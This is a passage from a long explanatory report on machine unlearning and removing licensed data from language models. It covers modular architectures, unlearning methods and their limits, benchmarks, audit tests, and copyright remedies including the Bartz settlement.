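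SISA is hard to apply to a chatbot. Twenty models can vote on whether a picture shows a cat, but not usefully on a paragraph, since each will write a different one. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) addresses this problem for other tasks with new ways of combining the answers, such as adding up counts from each model. A chatbot could average the models' predictions for each token, but it would have to run 20 models for every answer, each trained on a small part of the data. Recent work still applies SISA mainly to simpler systems. For example, *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) uses it to remove whole categories from image classifiers.

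### Modules that a developer can remove

FlexOlmo, developed by the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, is a design for language models that uses a mixture of experts. A mixture-of-experts model contains several parallel modules, and a small component called a router selects which of them process each token.

The developer first trains an ordinary model on public data. Each data owner takes a copy, adds a second module to each layer, and trains the new modules and their router entry on its own data. The rest of the model stays frozen, so every owner's modules learn to work with the same base. The developer then combines the modules into one model without receiving the owners' data. To withdraw a source, the developer deletes that owner's modules and router entry, which requires no further training.

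Shi and colleagues tested the design with a 7-billion-parameter public model and seven other data sources, including news, creative writing, academic papers and Reddit posts. The combined model averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone and 47.6 for the best earlier method of merging separately trained models.

Keeping the sources apart reduced performance. In a smaller test with four sources, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. A conventional mixture of experts trained on all the data together scored 51.5 but used twice as much computation. With the same computation as FlexOlmo and half the data, the conventional model scored 46.3.

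The separate modules can still memorise their owners' data. Shi and colleagues gave FlexOlmo, with the mathematics module included, the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics source. They sampled ten continuations of each and counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. They extracted 0.7% of the documents this way. The same test extracted 0.1% from a public model that had never seen the data, probably because some openings have an obvious continuation. Deleting the module also deletes the passages memorised in it, which gives the licensor a protection that an output filter can't.

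The guarantee holds only if the public data and the other owners' data contain no copies of the withdrawn source. It is also slightly weaker if the developer takes an optional last step, adjusting all the router entries together on public text chosen because it resembles the owners' data. A faint trace of a withdrawn source could then remain in the other entries. Skipping this step lowered the average score only from 52.4 to 51.3, which seems a reasonable loss for a cleaner removal.

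The design also takes a lot of computing power to run. The eight-source model has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion of them for each token, nearly three times as many as the public model uses. Each new source adds more than 4 billion parameters, so a developer with a hundred licensors would probably have to group them, and then couldn't remove one alone without retraining its group. Shi and colleagues made most of their "closed" sources by sorting or processing public material, so the experiment doesn't show how well the design works with real licensors' archives. The design also can't help a developer that has already trained an ordinary model on all its data together.

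### Newer designs in 2026

Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to post-training in *Train Separately, Merge Together* and found that they couldn't keep all the shared layers frozen. With those layers frozen, a module for using software tools scored 20.3 on tool use, barely better than a model with no such training. It scored 46.4 when the layers that read and write tokens were allowed to change. They therefore let each module's training change some shared layers, and averaged the different versions when they combined the modules.

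The final modular model scored 49.1 overall, close to the 50.5 from retraining on all the new data together. Replacing one module did not require retraining the others. A better coding module raised the coding score from 33.4 to 49.9 and hardly affected anything else.

For a licensor, though, this design is less reliable than FlexOlmo, because deleting a module leaves its contribution to the averaged layers in place. If the developer had kept the separate versions of those layers, it could presumably average them again without that module's version and then retrain the router. Morrison and colleagues tested adding and replacing modules, but those tests don't show how much of a withdrawn source would remain.

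*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) lets the modules specialise on their own. During training, all the tokens in a document have to use the same limited pool of modules, and over time different groups of modules come to handle different subjects. A user who needs only mathematics can keep a quarter of the modules and lose about one percentage point of performance. But because the groups form around subjects rather than owners, deleting the modules that handle news would remove much of what the model learned from every newspaper, while some of the withdrawn publisher's influence would remain in the shared parts.

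Wang and colleagues criticise FlexOlmo for requiring someone to label the training data by category in advance, which can be difficult and somewhat arbitrary. This objection is fair for general web text but matters less for licensed data, because the developer should already know who supplied each file.

Other designs keep removable data out of the shared weights. *Separable Expert Architecture* (2026) stores everything about a user in a separate file, so deleting the file removes that user's data. *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) puts removable examples in an external memory that the model reads when it makes a prediction. Both are closer to retrieval than to ordinary training. They could suit a developer that wants to adapt a model to one customer's documents, but they don't offer a way to teach a model general language skills from a publisher's archive and later remove those skills.

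### How much performance a developer loses

Removing a source may hardly affect a model, or it may ruin the model for a particular use. When Shi and colleagues deleted FlexOlmo's news module, the model got worse at writing news but changed little on unrelated tasks. Their other results suggest that some sources matter much more:

| Task | Public data only | With all seven added sources |
|---|---|---|
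| Writing news | 76.0 | 80.7 |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 62.2 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 48.5 |
| Coding | 1.1 | 17.2 |

The table compares training on none of the seven added sources with training on all of them, so it doesn't measure the loss from dropping just one. But a model trained further on the mathematics source alone scored 53.1 in mathematics, so most of the gain in mathematics probably came from that source. The model had already learned to write passable news from the public data, but had learned almost no mathematics.

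Some types of published work can also be more valuable to a model than others. In 2024 Javier de la Rosa and colleagues trained Norwegian language models with and without copyrighted material. Adding books and newspapers together tended to improve the models, but adding fiction seemed to make them worse. A novelist and a newspaper that withdraw their work from the same model's training data may therefore have very different bargaining positions.

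These experiments removed or added whole categories, whereas a withdrawal usually involves one supplier. If a developer loses one newspaper and keeps thirty, the others will cover most of the same events, so the loss should be smaller than the figures for news as a whole. The loss should be larger for a supplier with no substitute, such as the only publisher of repair manuals for a make of aircraft. Before spending millions of dollars on retraining, the developer can estimate the loss by training two small models, one with the supplier's data and one without, and comparing them on the tasks its customers care about. The result won't carry over exactly to a large model, but it gives both sides a better basis than guesswork for discussing a price.

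The developer may also be able to replace the withdrawn data. Morrison and colleagues got their large improvement in coding partly by switching to a newer dataset. A developer that has to retrain anyway can add better data at the same time, and the new model may be better than the old one.

### Leaving the archive out of the next model

Most developers would rather train a new model than rebuild a two-year-old one, and they may already be planning to. A publisher could therefore accept a weaker remedy, under which the developer leaves the archive out of its next model and retires the old one on a fixed date. Some AI music companies have agreed to replace their models in this way.

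Leaving the archive out of the next model and retiring the old one by a deadline costs the developer much less than retraining the old one, since it was going to pay for the next model anyway. The only extra work is to find copies of the archive and move customers by the deadline, though the developer must also accept any loss of quality. The publisher gets an end date for the old model and a promise of no new training on the archive. Until that date, nothing is removed from the old model, which keeps working as before.

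OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and removed it from ChatGPT in April 2025, but continued to sell software developers access to it. An agreement to retire a model "in the ordinary course" could therefore leave it in use for more than two years after a licence ends, most of the length of the three-year licence in the opening case.

A developer may retire a model without deleting it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. A company might have good reasons to keep the weights, such as research or preserving evidence, but a publisher whose books the model has memorised may still object to a stored copy.

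The agreement should also define what counts as a new model. The developer has to start from random weights or from a checkpoint saved before training on the archive, and keep the old model's outputs out of the training data. Otherwise, the developer could fine-tune the old model and rename it.

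## Unlearning: changing a trained model to remove the data's influence

A developer that can't afford to retrain a model and doesn't want to wait for the next one can try to change the existing model's weights. This sometimes takes only minutes on a model that took weeks to train. Several methods can stop a language model from reproducing a work, but there is little evidence that any of them removes all of a source's influence from a large model.

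### What the word promises

The exact definition of unlearning is the one that Bourtoule and colleagues applied to retraining: each possible model must be exactly as likely as if the developer had never had the data. Hardly any method can achieve this on a large model without retraining, so most researchers allow a small difference. The best-known version uses two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). It requires that, for every set S of possible models,

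Pr[unlearned model is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in S] + δ

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. Pr means probability, and e is about 2.718. S can be any group of models, such as all those that would recite the first page of a withdrawn novel. ε limits how many times likelier an outcome can become, and δ is a small extra allowance on top of that limit. If both are zero, the unlearning is exact.

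Suppose retraining without the novel would produce a model that recites the page one time in a thousand, perhaps because other websites quote it. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, the unlearned model's chance of reciting the page is at most 0.11%. With ε = 5, the limit is almost 15%. A developer that claims a mathematical guarantee should therefore state its ε.

Yoon and colleagues argue that researchers should use the term "machine unlearning" only for methods that aim to match the result of retraining a model without a specific set of data, called the forget set. Many papers also use the term for making certain text less likely, scrambling a model's internal signals on a topic, overwriting facts, training the model to say it doesn't know, or filtering its answers. A model can pass many published tests of unlearning by refusing to answer, even if it has kept everything it learned.

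Whether unlearning removes the data's influence or only suppresses outputs affects what a developer can honestly tell a licensor. A songwriter who only wants a chatbot to stop printing her lyrics may be satisfied with suppression, and Yoon and colleagues accept that this is often enough when the aim is to control outputs. A publisher whose contract bans any use of material derived from its archive has asked for more than suppression. A model that has lost the publisher's articles may invent details about the events they covered, so the developer may also want to train it to refuse some questions.

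### How the methods work

The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse, changing the weights to increase the model's error on the forget set. Used alone, it can quickly damage the rest of the model, so developers usually add a penalty. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (2026) tests a common version, which minimises

loss = −(error on the forget set) + (error on the retain set)

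A variant replaces the last term with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained text.

The error on the forget set has no upper limit, so the software can keep lowering the loss by making a novel ever less likely, long after the model has stopped reciting it. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is designed to avoid this. In the form that Yu and colleagues use, the loss for a passage is equivalent to

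(2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p is the probability that the current model gives the passage, p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a positive number the developer chooses. At the start p equals p₀, and NPO pushes the probability down as hard as gradient ascent does. With β = 1, the push has fallen to about 2% of its initial strength by the time the passage is a hundred times less likely. The name comes from methods that train a model to prefer one answer to another, though NPO uses only the answer to avoid. A simpler version, SimNPO, drops the comparison with the original model.

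Other methods change the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that its layers pass to one another as it processes text. Representation misdirection unlearning (RMU) trains the model to produce meaningless representations for the withdrawn material and normal ones for everything else. Yoon and colleagues call such methods obfuscation, because a model that had never been trained on a novel wouldn't produce meaningless representations of it. UNDIAL instead lowers the scores of the withdrawn words in the model's own predictions, then trains the model on the adjusted predictions.

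Certified methods come with a mathematical proof of a particular ε and δ. Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, describe the usual approach. The developer first estimates where retraining would have ended:

new weights = old weights + (m / (n − m)) × H⁻¹ × g

Here n is the number of training examples, m is the number to remove, and g is the gradient of the error on the removed examples. H, the Hessian, records how the gradient on the retained examples changes as each weight changes. The developer then adds random noise to every weight to hide any remaining difference from the retrained model. The noise has a standard deviation of

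σ = (Δ / ε) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

where Δ is an upper limit on that difference. Basaran and colleagues also cover developers that no longer have the retained data. These developers can use similar data instead, but must add more noise the less similar it is.

The proof assumes that the error is strongly convex, meaning that its graph is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and that the error, its slope and its curvature don't change too abruptly. Some simple classifiers meet these conditions, but neural networks generally don't. Even if they did, the amount of noise would be a problem. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 4.8 times Δ. Because every weight gets its own noise, a model with 70 billion weights would move a distance of about 1.3 million times Δ.

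*Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) reports that newer certified methods don't need convexity, but that the model's performance can still fall noticeably as the number of weights grows. It proposes training first on anonymised data, saving the resulting model, and then fine-tuning it on the originals. When someone asks for deletion, the developer returns to the saved model and fine-tunes it on the remaining originals. This protects people's identities, but would do little for a publisher that objects to any use of its articles.

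Most unlearning methods need the forget set itself, so a developer that deletes the licensed files on the day the licence ends can't run gradient ascent on them later. A developer that has promised to destroy the data should agree with the licensor to unlearn first and delete afterwards, or plan to use a method that doesn't need the files.

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen et al., 2026) describes RELOAD, an unlearning method that doesn't need access to the data being removed. At the end of training, the developer stores the gradient of the error on the whole dataset. Later, the developer calculates the gradient on the data being kept and subtracts it from the stored one, which leaves the gradient for the data being removed. The developer then takes one step of gradient ascent, resets the weights most closely tied to the removed data, and fine-tunes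 the model on the remaining data. This took less than eight minutes on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. But the researchers were removing information about invented people, which is probably much easier than removing an archive that the model saw throughout its original training.

### Why the model and the archive aren't enough

Two theoretical results show that no unlearning method can match retraining in general if it uses only the model and the archive to be unlearned, without the rest of the training data.

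Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, point out that different datasets can produce the same model. Suppose a model stores only the smallest number in its training data. It stores 3 whether it is trained on 3, 5 and 9 or on 3, 8 and 9. If someone withdraws the 3, retraining would give 5 in the first case and 8 in the second. An unlearning program that has only the stored 3 and the request to remove it doesn't have enough information to determine which answer is right.

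Radić and colleagues prove similar results for several standard learning methods. For one type of classifier, no useful unlearning program of this kind can guarantee any fixed ε, even for a single deletion. Avoiding this limit requires the model to store enough information about its training data to work out the right answer. For a program much like the one above, handling up to m deletions requires storing at least on the order of m times as much information as ordinary training does. Language models memorise some of their training data, but they are not designed to keep the information a later deletion would need. To remove data with little computation, a developer may therefore have to save something from training besides the model, such as the retained data or a checkpoint.

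Yu and colleagues consider the opposite case, in which different models should end up the same. Developers train language models in stages, and the order of the stages affects the final weights. Two models can learn the same data in different orders and still have the same retrained model as their target. Yu and colleagues ask whether one local method (one that uses only gradients from the forget set) can bring both models to that target without knowing the order.

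Their theorem concerns linear regression with more adjustable numbers than data points. One model learns dataset A and then B, and the other learns B and then A, with a penalty in each stage for moving far from the previous weights. Both then go through gradient ascent on the same forget set. The distance between their predictions eventually grows at least in proportion to

(1 + ρ)^(2t)

where t is the number of steps and ρ is a positive number that depends on the forget set and on how the models differed at the start. After enough steps, at most one of them can be within any chosen distance of the retrained model.

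In the experiment described earlier, Yu and colleagues trained five language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on four datasets in different orders. The datasets covered general instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals came first, second, third or last, while the other datasets stayed in the same order, so without the refusals all four versions of each model would have had the same training sequence. When the researchers unlearned the refusals with gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, the versions diverged within a few steps. For the two largest models, the effect on mathematics accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points between orderings.

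Training order can also determine whether unlearning affects paraphrases. In a smaller experiment, the researchers taught a model two wordings of the same unsafe answer and one refusal, in six different orders, and then unlearned one of the wordings. With four of the orders, only that wording became unlikely. With the other two, both wordings did. A developer that tests only for exact quotations could miss a close paraphrase that the model still produces.

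The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, and the experiments show divergence but don't prove that every local method must fail on every model. The result also doesn't apply to methods that use the retain set, methods that prepare for removal during training (as SISA and FlexOlmo do), or certified methods with stronger assumptions or more access. The original developer usually has its retain set and training records, so it may be able to use one of these methods. The result is a bigger obstacle for a company that has downloaded someone else's weights and received only a list of works to remove.

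### From invented authors to real songs and books

Early benchmarks used small, artificial tasks. TOFU, released in 2024, has researchers fine-tune a model on questions and answers about 200 authors and then try to remove what it learned about some of them. Because the authors are invented, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else. MUSE, from the same year, uses news articles and books. It measures whether a model still repeats the text, whether it can answer questions about it, and whether someone can tell that the text was in its training data.

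The TOFU and MUSE benchmarks both include a model retrained without the forget set. But Yoon and colleagues found that some later studies used TOFU without this comparison and counted wrong answers as success. MUSE's scores for repetition and knowledge have a similar flaw, because a lower score always counts as better, even if a retrained model would score above zero.

Some scores are also poor at detecting what a model knows. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 small models on certain TOFU facts and 30 without them, then tested how well 12 scores distinguished the two groups. ROUGE, a common score that measures how much a model's answer overlaps with the correct one, ranked a model that knew the facts above one that did not in only 79% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) extended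 the comparison to 20 scores and 150 unlearned models. Its new score, which examines the model's internal signals, came first overall.

The choice of score also matters for copyrighted text. *Hubble* (2025) trained matching language models from scratch, with and without inserted passages. In one 8-billion-parameter model, a probability-based score detected Wikipedia passages that had appeared four times in the training data, while a test for exact reproduction detected nothing until passages had appeared 16 times.

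Following the advice to add licensed data late in training makes a restart cheaper, but it may also increase memorisation. In *Hubble*'s smaller models, passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training left no memorised text by the end, while passages that appeared only in the last quarter were easier to extract than passages spread throughout training.

*What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) reports a test much closer to a real takedown request. The researchers started with a list of 50 works and had to find the relevant training text themselves, which is difficult because fragments turn up in unexpected places. One training collection had parts of "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents, and the researchers found its lyrics in a Python file and a sandwich review.

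They tested six models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. They gave each model 100 characters from a work and counted the passage as extractable if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of continuing with exactly the next 100 characters. After unlearning, they counted the passages still extractable from the 50 works, and from other songs and books that the method should have left alone. The table gives averages for three of the models. The forget set came either from a keyword search of training data or directly from the passages in the test. Using the test passages gives the method an unrealistic advantage.

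| Method | Source of the forget set | Fewer extractable passages in the 50 works | Fewer in other works | General ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | Search | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| UNDIAL | Search | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| RMU | Search | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| SimNPO | Test passages | 100% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| UNDIAL | Test passages | 100% | 84.1% | +0.1 |
| RMU | Test passages | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |

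Even with search results, UNDIAL removed nearly all the extractable passages in the requested works and did little damage to general ability. But it also removed more than four-fifths of the extractable passages in works nobody had asked to suppress. A model retrained without the 50 works should still be able to reproduce many of the others, so UNDIAL seems to have made the models worse at reciting songs and books in general. A developer might not mind this for other copyrighted lyrics, but probably would if its customers wanted accurate quotations from public-domain books or works it still licensed.

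In five of the table's six rows, the models' accuracy on factual questions about the songs and books fell by only about one to three percentage points on average. The exception was SimNPO with the test passages, where accuracy fell by 9.6 points on average and by 21.9 for one model, Qwen3 8B. Jha and colleagues wanted the models to keep answering these questions, because someone who asks a chatbot not to print a song's lyrics usually doesn't mind if it can say what the song is about. A publisher that wants its work's influence removed would be less satisfied with a model that can still answer them.

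The results also varied greatly between models. When SimNPO used the test passages, Llama 3.1 8B lost 37.6 percentage points on a reasoning test, but OLMo 3 7B lost only 0.1. A developer can't assume that a method will work on its model just because it worked on another of similar size.

### When removed text comes back

Many developers compress a model before deploying it by storing each weight in fewer bits, a process called quantisation. *QUAIL* (2026) explains how this can undo unlearning. Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a limited set of values. Unlearning methods often change the weights only slightly to avoid damaging the model, and rounding can erase those changes.

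Suppose a group of weights ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, and unlearning changes one of them by 0.001. If each weight is stored in four bits, it can take only 16 values, about 0.013 apart, so the changed weight will usually round to the same value as before. Eight bits allow 256 values, about 0.0008 apart, so the changed weight will round to a different value.

*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Eight-bit compression was harmless, but four-bit compression brought back removed content even in models that had passed tests before compression. None of the methods combined strong removal, good performance and resistance to compression.

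Newer methods may solve much of this problem. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that, with its own method, four-bit compression raised the MUSE score for repeating news articles from 1.1 to 5.8 out of 100, and the score for knowing their contents from 19.4 to 28.8. Neither score rose on books. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also reports much better resistance to compression, from a method that takes the later rounding into account during unlearning.

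Fine-tuning can bring back removed material too. Any model will learn facts it is trained on, so the useful comparison is with a model that never had them. Dorna and colleagues found that many unlearned models regained the facts faster than such a model learned them, which suggests that some of the knowledge was still there. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a set of tests for models that handle both images and text, uses separate parts of the related material for fine-tuning and testing so that the fine-tuning doesn't simply supply the answers.

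Recovery of unlearned data is a particular problem with released weights, because anyone can download them and try to recover the data by compressing or fine-tuning the model. Recovery could also help a baker whose illness was reported in a local newspaper show that the weights still hold her data.

### How deletion can expose data

Even perfect retraining can reveal the removed text to someone who has both the old and new models. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, predict each token of the removed text with

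log q = log p_new + w × (log p_old − log p_new)

Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the two models give a token, q is the resulting score, and w sets how much the attack exaggerates the difference between them.

Suppose the withdrawn novel contains "The ferry left without Marta". After "without", the old model gives "him" a probability of 0.5 and "Marta" 0.4, so on its own it is more likely to write "him". The retrained model gives them 0.6 and 0.1. With w = 2, the score is p_old² ÷ p_new, or about 0.42 for "him" and 1.6 for "Marta". The attack picks "Marta" because retraining made that word much less likely.

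Wu and colleagues tested this on fine-tuned models, giving the attacker the first half of each removed text. On MUSE, the old Phi-1.5 model alone reproduced the second half exactly in 10.1% of cases, and using both models raised this to 22.4%. For Llama 2 7B, the figure rose from 38.4% to 43.8%. The retrained models alone reproduced it in only 0.4% and 1.3% of cases, so the retraining had worked. A developer can reduce the risk by withdrawing the old model when it releases the new one, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

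Deleting one person's data can also expose other people's. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a median. Suppose five people earn $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000, and a service publishes the median, $40,000. The highest earner withdraws, and the service recalculates using the lower of the two middle values. It now publishes $30,000, which is another person's salary. The paper also constructs a task that an algorithm can perform privately on a fixed dataset. If the algorithm is instead retrained after a few deletions, an attacker can reconstruct almost all the remaining data. Neither example establishes that one publisher's withdrawal would expose another's archive in a language model.

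Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* that matching the result of retraining only keeps a system's answers consistent with its current data, and that privacy needs a separate guarantee covering everything the system releases over time. They achieve both with little or no extra error for tasks such as clustering and simple statistics, but prove that for some other tasks achieving both reduces accuracy.

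### How to test a developer's claim

A licensor should first ask whether the developer claims that the model no longer reproduces the archive, or that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the archive. Extraction tests may be enough to check the first claim, but checking the second requires all the tests below.

| Test | What a good result supports | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Small retrained comparison | The method can match retraining on this kind of data | That it did so on the full-size model |
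| Extraction | The model no longer readily reproduces the sampled passages | That the archive has no other influence |
| Membership | The archive looks no more familiar to the model than unseen text | That no article left a trace |
| Retained ability | The model has the skills it would have had without the archive | Where each remaining skill came from |

Some of these tests need the model's probabilities, so an independent auditor will usually have to run them on the developer's systems. The auditor should switch off output filters and test the weights in the same compressed form that customers use.

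For the comparison, the developer uses its usual methods to train several small models with the archive and several without it. It needs several of each because training is partly random. It then applies its unlearning method to the models trained with the archive and checks whether they behave like those trained without it. Failure at this scale is a good reason to reject the method, but success is weaker evidence that it will work on the full-size model, since *Hubble* found that larger models memorise passages after fewer repetitions. If the developer used the archive only for fine-tuning, it may be able to train a full-size comparison model, but then it might as well deploy that model, since it was trained without the archive.

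To test for extraction, the auditor measures how likely the model is to continue both famous and obscure passages correctly. The auditor should repeat the test after four-bit compression, and again after fine-tuning the model on part of the archive, using passages from the rest. The auditor should compare the results with those from a model that wasn't trained on the archive. Jha and colleagues cite research showing that models can sometimes complete a text word for word even when the training data contains no exact match, so one successful extraction doesn't prove that unlearning failed.

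A membership test checks whether the archive's articles are more predictable to the model than similar articles it wasn't trained on. The publisher could supply unlicensed articles from the same period for comparison, since newer ones may be less predictable only because they cover newer events. Auditors often report the chance that a random archive article is more predictable than a random unseen one. A result of 50% means the test can't distinguish the two groups. A result far below 50% is also a warning sign, because the archive is now less predictable to the model than text it has never seen. The auditor should run the same test on the original model first. If the test can't detect the archive there, which is likely for articles that appeared only once in the training data, a result of 50% after unlearning is little evidence that the unlearning worked.

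The tests of retained ability should cover both general tasks and skills that the archive may have taught. Suppose the archive consists of worked solutions to mathematics problems. The small model trained without it scores 20% on new problems, while the small unlearned model scores 45%. Much of the archive's influence has survived, even if the unlearned model can't recite any of the solutions. If both models scored 45%, the publisher would have no reason to object to the score.

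## Court orders and compensation

A publisher can go to court if it doubts the developer's claims about unlearning or if the developer refuses its demands. It can seek compensation, an order concerning the model, or both. Compensation is usually easier to get because a judge can estimate what the licence was worth, whereas an order to stop using the model may cost the developer far more than the publisher has lost.

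### When a judge will order a developer to stop

In the United States, an owner that proves infringement isn't automatically entitled to an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case, the Supreme Court required the owner to show four things:

- it has suffered an irreparable injury;
- money would not adequately compensate it;
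- the balance of hardships between the two sides justifies an order;
- an order would not harm the public interest.

The Court noted that it had taken the same approach to copyright. Judges also ask whether money would be enough before they order a company to keep a contractual promise, such as one to switch off a model.

A former licensor has difficulty meeting the first two requirements because it once sold permission to train on its archive, so the developer can argue that another payment would make up for its loss. MercExchange faced the same argument because it had been willing to license its patent. The trial judge refused an injunction partly for that reason, but the Supreme Court said that willingness to license doesn't automatically rule one out.

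The publisher has a stronger case for a court order if it is losing customers to the model. A lost licence fee is easy to calculate, but a legal publisher whose subscribers have moved to a competing AI tool may never win them back or learn how many left.

The balance of hardships often favours the developer of a large model. In the earlier example, retraining cost about $12.9 million in computing, and taking the model offline for three months cost another $30 million in revenue. Judges have little sympathy for a company that would lose only the profits from its infringement. But a developer that trained under a valid licence, unlike one that trained on pirated books, can say that it built the model honestly.

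Four justices added in *eBay* that damages may be enough when a patent covers a small component of a product and the owner wants an injunction mainly as leverage in negotiations. That reasoning seems to apply to a general model trained on thousands of sources, but it applies poorly to a model that the developer fine-tuned on one publisher's archive and sells on that basis.

A judge can also choose a milder order. The developer might have to filter its outputs, leave the archive out of its next model, or retire the existing one by a fixed date. Or the judge might let the use continue for a fee. In a patent case about Toyota's hybrid cars, a trial judge refused an injunction and set a royalty of $25 a car. The Federal Circuit accepted in 2007 that judges may do this in some circumstances, but sent the case back because the judge hadn't explained the rate.

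### The freelance writers in *Tasini*

The closest older case about works stored in a larger product is *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001). Six freelance writers sold articles to newspapers and a magazine, and the publishers then supplied the articles to electronic databases without asking the writers. The Supreme Court held that this infringed the writers' copyrights because the databases presented each article separately rather than as part of the original issue.

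The publishers had warned that a ruling for the writers would leave gaps in the electronic record of history. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg answered that the decision didn't require an injunction. The two sides could agree on a payment, and the courts and Congress could draw on existing systems, such as the blanket licences that music societies sell to broadcasters.

The *Times* nevertheless told freelancers that it would remove their articles unless they gave up their claims, and it expected to delete about 115,000 articles. A class action over similar databases led to a settlement of up to $18 million. Writers could refuse future use of their articles, but they would then receive a smaller payment. A court gave the settlement final approval in 2014, 13 years after the Supreme Court's decision.

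A developer can cite Ginsburg's opinion in *Tasini* to argue for paying instead of withdrawing its model. It can add that the publishers in that case could delete one writer's articles and leave the rest of the database alone, while a developer can't remove one archive from a model's weights. This makes an order against a model more burdensome, but it also makes a court-approved payment worse for the owner. A writer in the database settlement could take less money and have her articles removed, whereas an owner who accepts payment for a model has to wait for the developer to retire it before the archive is out of use.

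### Destroying copies and models

Under section 503 of the U.S. Copyright Act, a judge who finds infringement may order the destruction "or other reasonable disposition" of copies made or used in violation of the owner's rights. The order may also cover printing plates, master tapes and other articles that can be used to make such copies. Because the section covers how copies are used as well as how they are made, a judge could order a developer to destroy training files that it made lawfully under a licence but used to infringe after the licence ended.

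Weights that contain memorised passages might count as copies of those passages, or as something like a master tape that can produce more copies. If the publisher can't prove memorisation, neither description fits well. The publisher could argue that the model is the product of infringing training, but section 503 doesn't mention products. The section also uses the word "may", which leaves the decision to the judge, who could accept a filter if the model has memorised only a few pages of one book.

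The rulings in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* did not order anyone to destroy a trained model. Neither did the Third Circuit's ruling against ROSS, which concerned fair use. In London, Getty's copyright claim about Stable Diffusion failed, so the judge had no reason to consider ordering the model's destruction. Fastcase has asked the court to order the destruction of Alexi's models, but the court has not yet decided. The FTC's model deletion orders are based on consumer protection law.

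The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the nine songs' lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, but did not expressly require it to destroy the models. OpenAI could comply by destroying them, moving them out of Germany, or removing the lyrics from the weights if it has a method that works.

German judges have less freedom than American ones to replace an injunction with money. An infringer can offer payment instead if it was neither deliberate nor negligent, if obeying the injunction would cause it disproportionate harm, and if the owner can reasonably be expected to accept money. The Munich judges considered OpenAI at least negligent. A developer that ignores the end date in its own licence would find it hard to show that it was not negligent, but one whose supplier turned out not to own the rights might be able to if it had checked the supplier's rights carefully.

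### Damages and profits

For breach of contract, a court tries to put the licensor where it would have been if the developer had kept its promise. If the developer promised to switch off its model but ran it for another year, the licensor's loss is probably the fee it could have charged for that year. The licensor usually can't claim the developer's profits in a contract case, even if they were much larger than the fee.

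Copyright law allows the owner to recover its actual losses, plus any profits the infringer made from the infringement that aren't already counted in those losses. A lost licence fee can count as a loss. In 2001 the Second Circuit let On Davis, a designer of decorative eyewear, claim the market value of a licence after Gap showed one of his pieces in an advertisement. Davis had asked for $2.5 million, and his evidence included a $50 fee a magazine had once paid him.

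Profits are harder to calculate for a model. The copyright owner has to prove only the infringer's revenue, and the infringer must then prove its costs and how much of the profit came from sources other than the infringement. But courts expect the revenue to have some connection with the infringement, so the publisher can't just present a chatbot's total sales. The developer will argue that its profit also came from its engineers, its chips and millions of other works.

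An owner can choose statutory damages instead, which don't require proof of loss:

| Type of infringement | Damages for each work |
|---|---|
| Innocent | As little as $200 |
| Ordinary | $750 to $30,000 |
| Wilful | Up to $150,000 |

Statutory damages for 1,000 books would be $750,000 to $30 million for ordinary infringement, and up to $150 million if it was wilful. For these awards, the owner generally must have registered each work before the infringement began. The parts of a compilation count as one work, so a newspaper may receive only one award for a whole issue, however many articles the developer copied.

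### The *Bartz* settlement

Anthropic avoided a trial over its pirated library by agreeing to pay $1.5 billion. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calls this the largest recovery ever in a copyright lawsuit. The settlement covers 482,460 listed books, all registered with the Copyright Office, and pays about $3,000 per book before costs are deducted. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), this is four times the usual statutory minimum of $750, which is also the most common award in copyright cases.

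Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. By then owners had claimed 91.3% of the books. Unclaimed money goes to the claimants, and the judge cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.6 million from the $187.5 million they requested. As a result, the payment is an estimated $3,127 a book after costs, according to Writer Beware. By default, an author whose publishing contract is still in force splits this equally with the publisher, but for educational works the split follows the contract.

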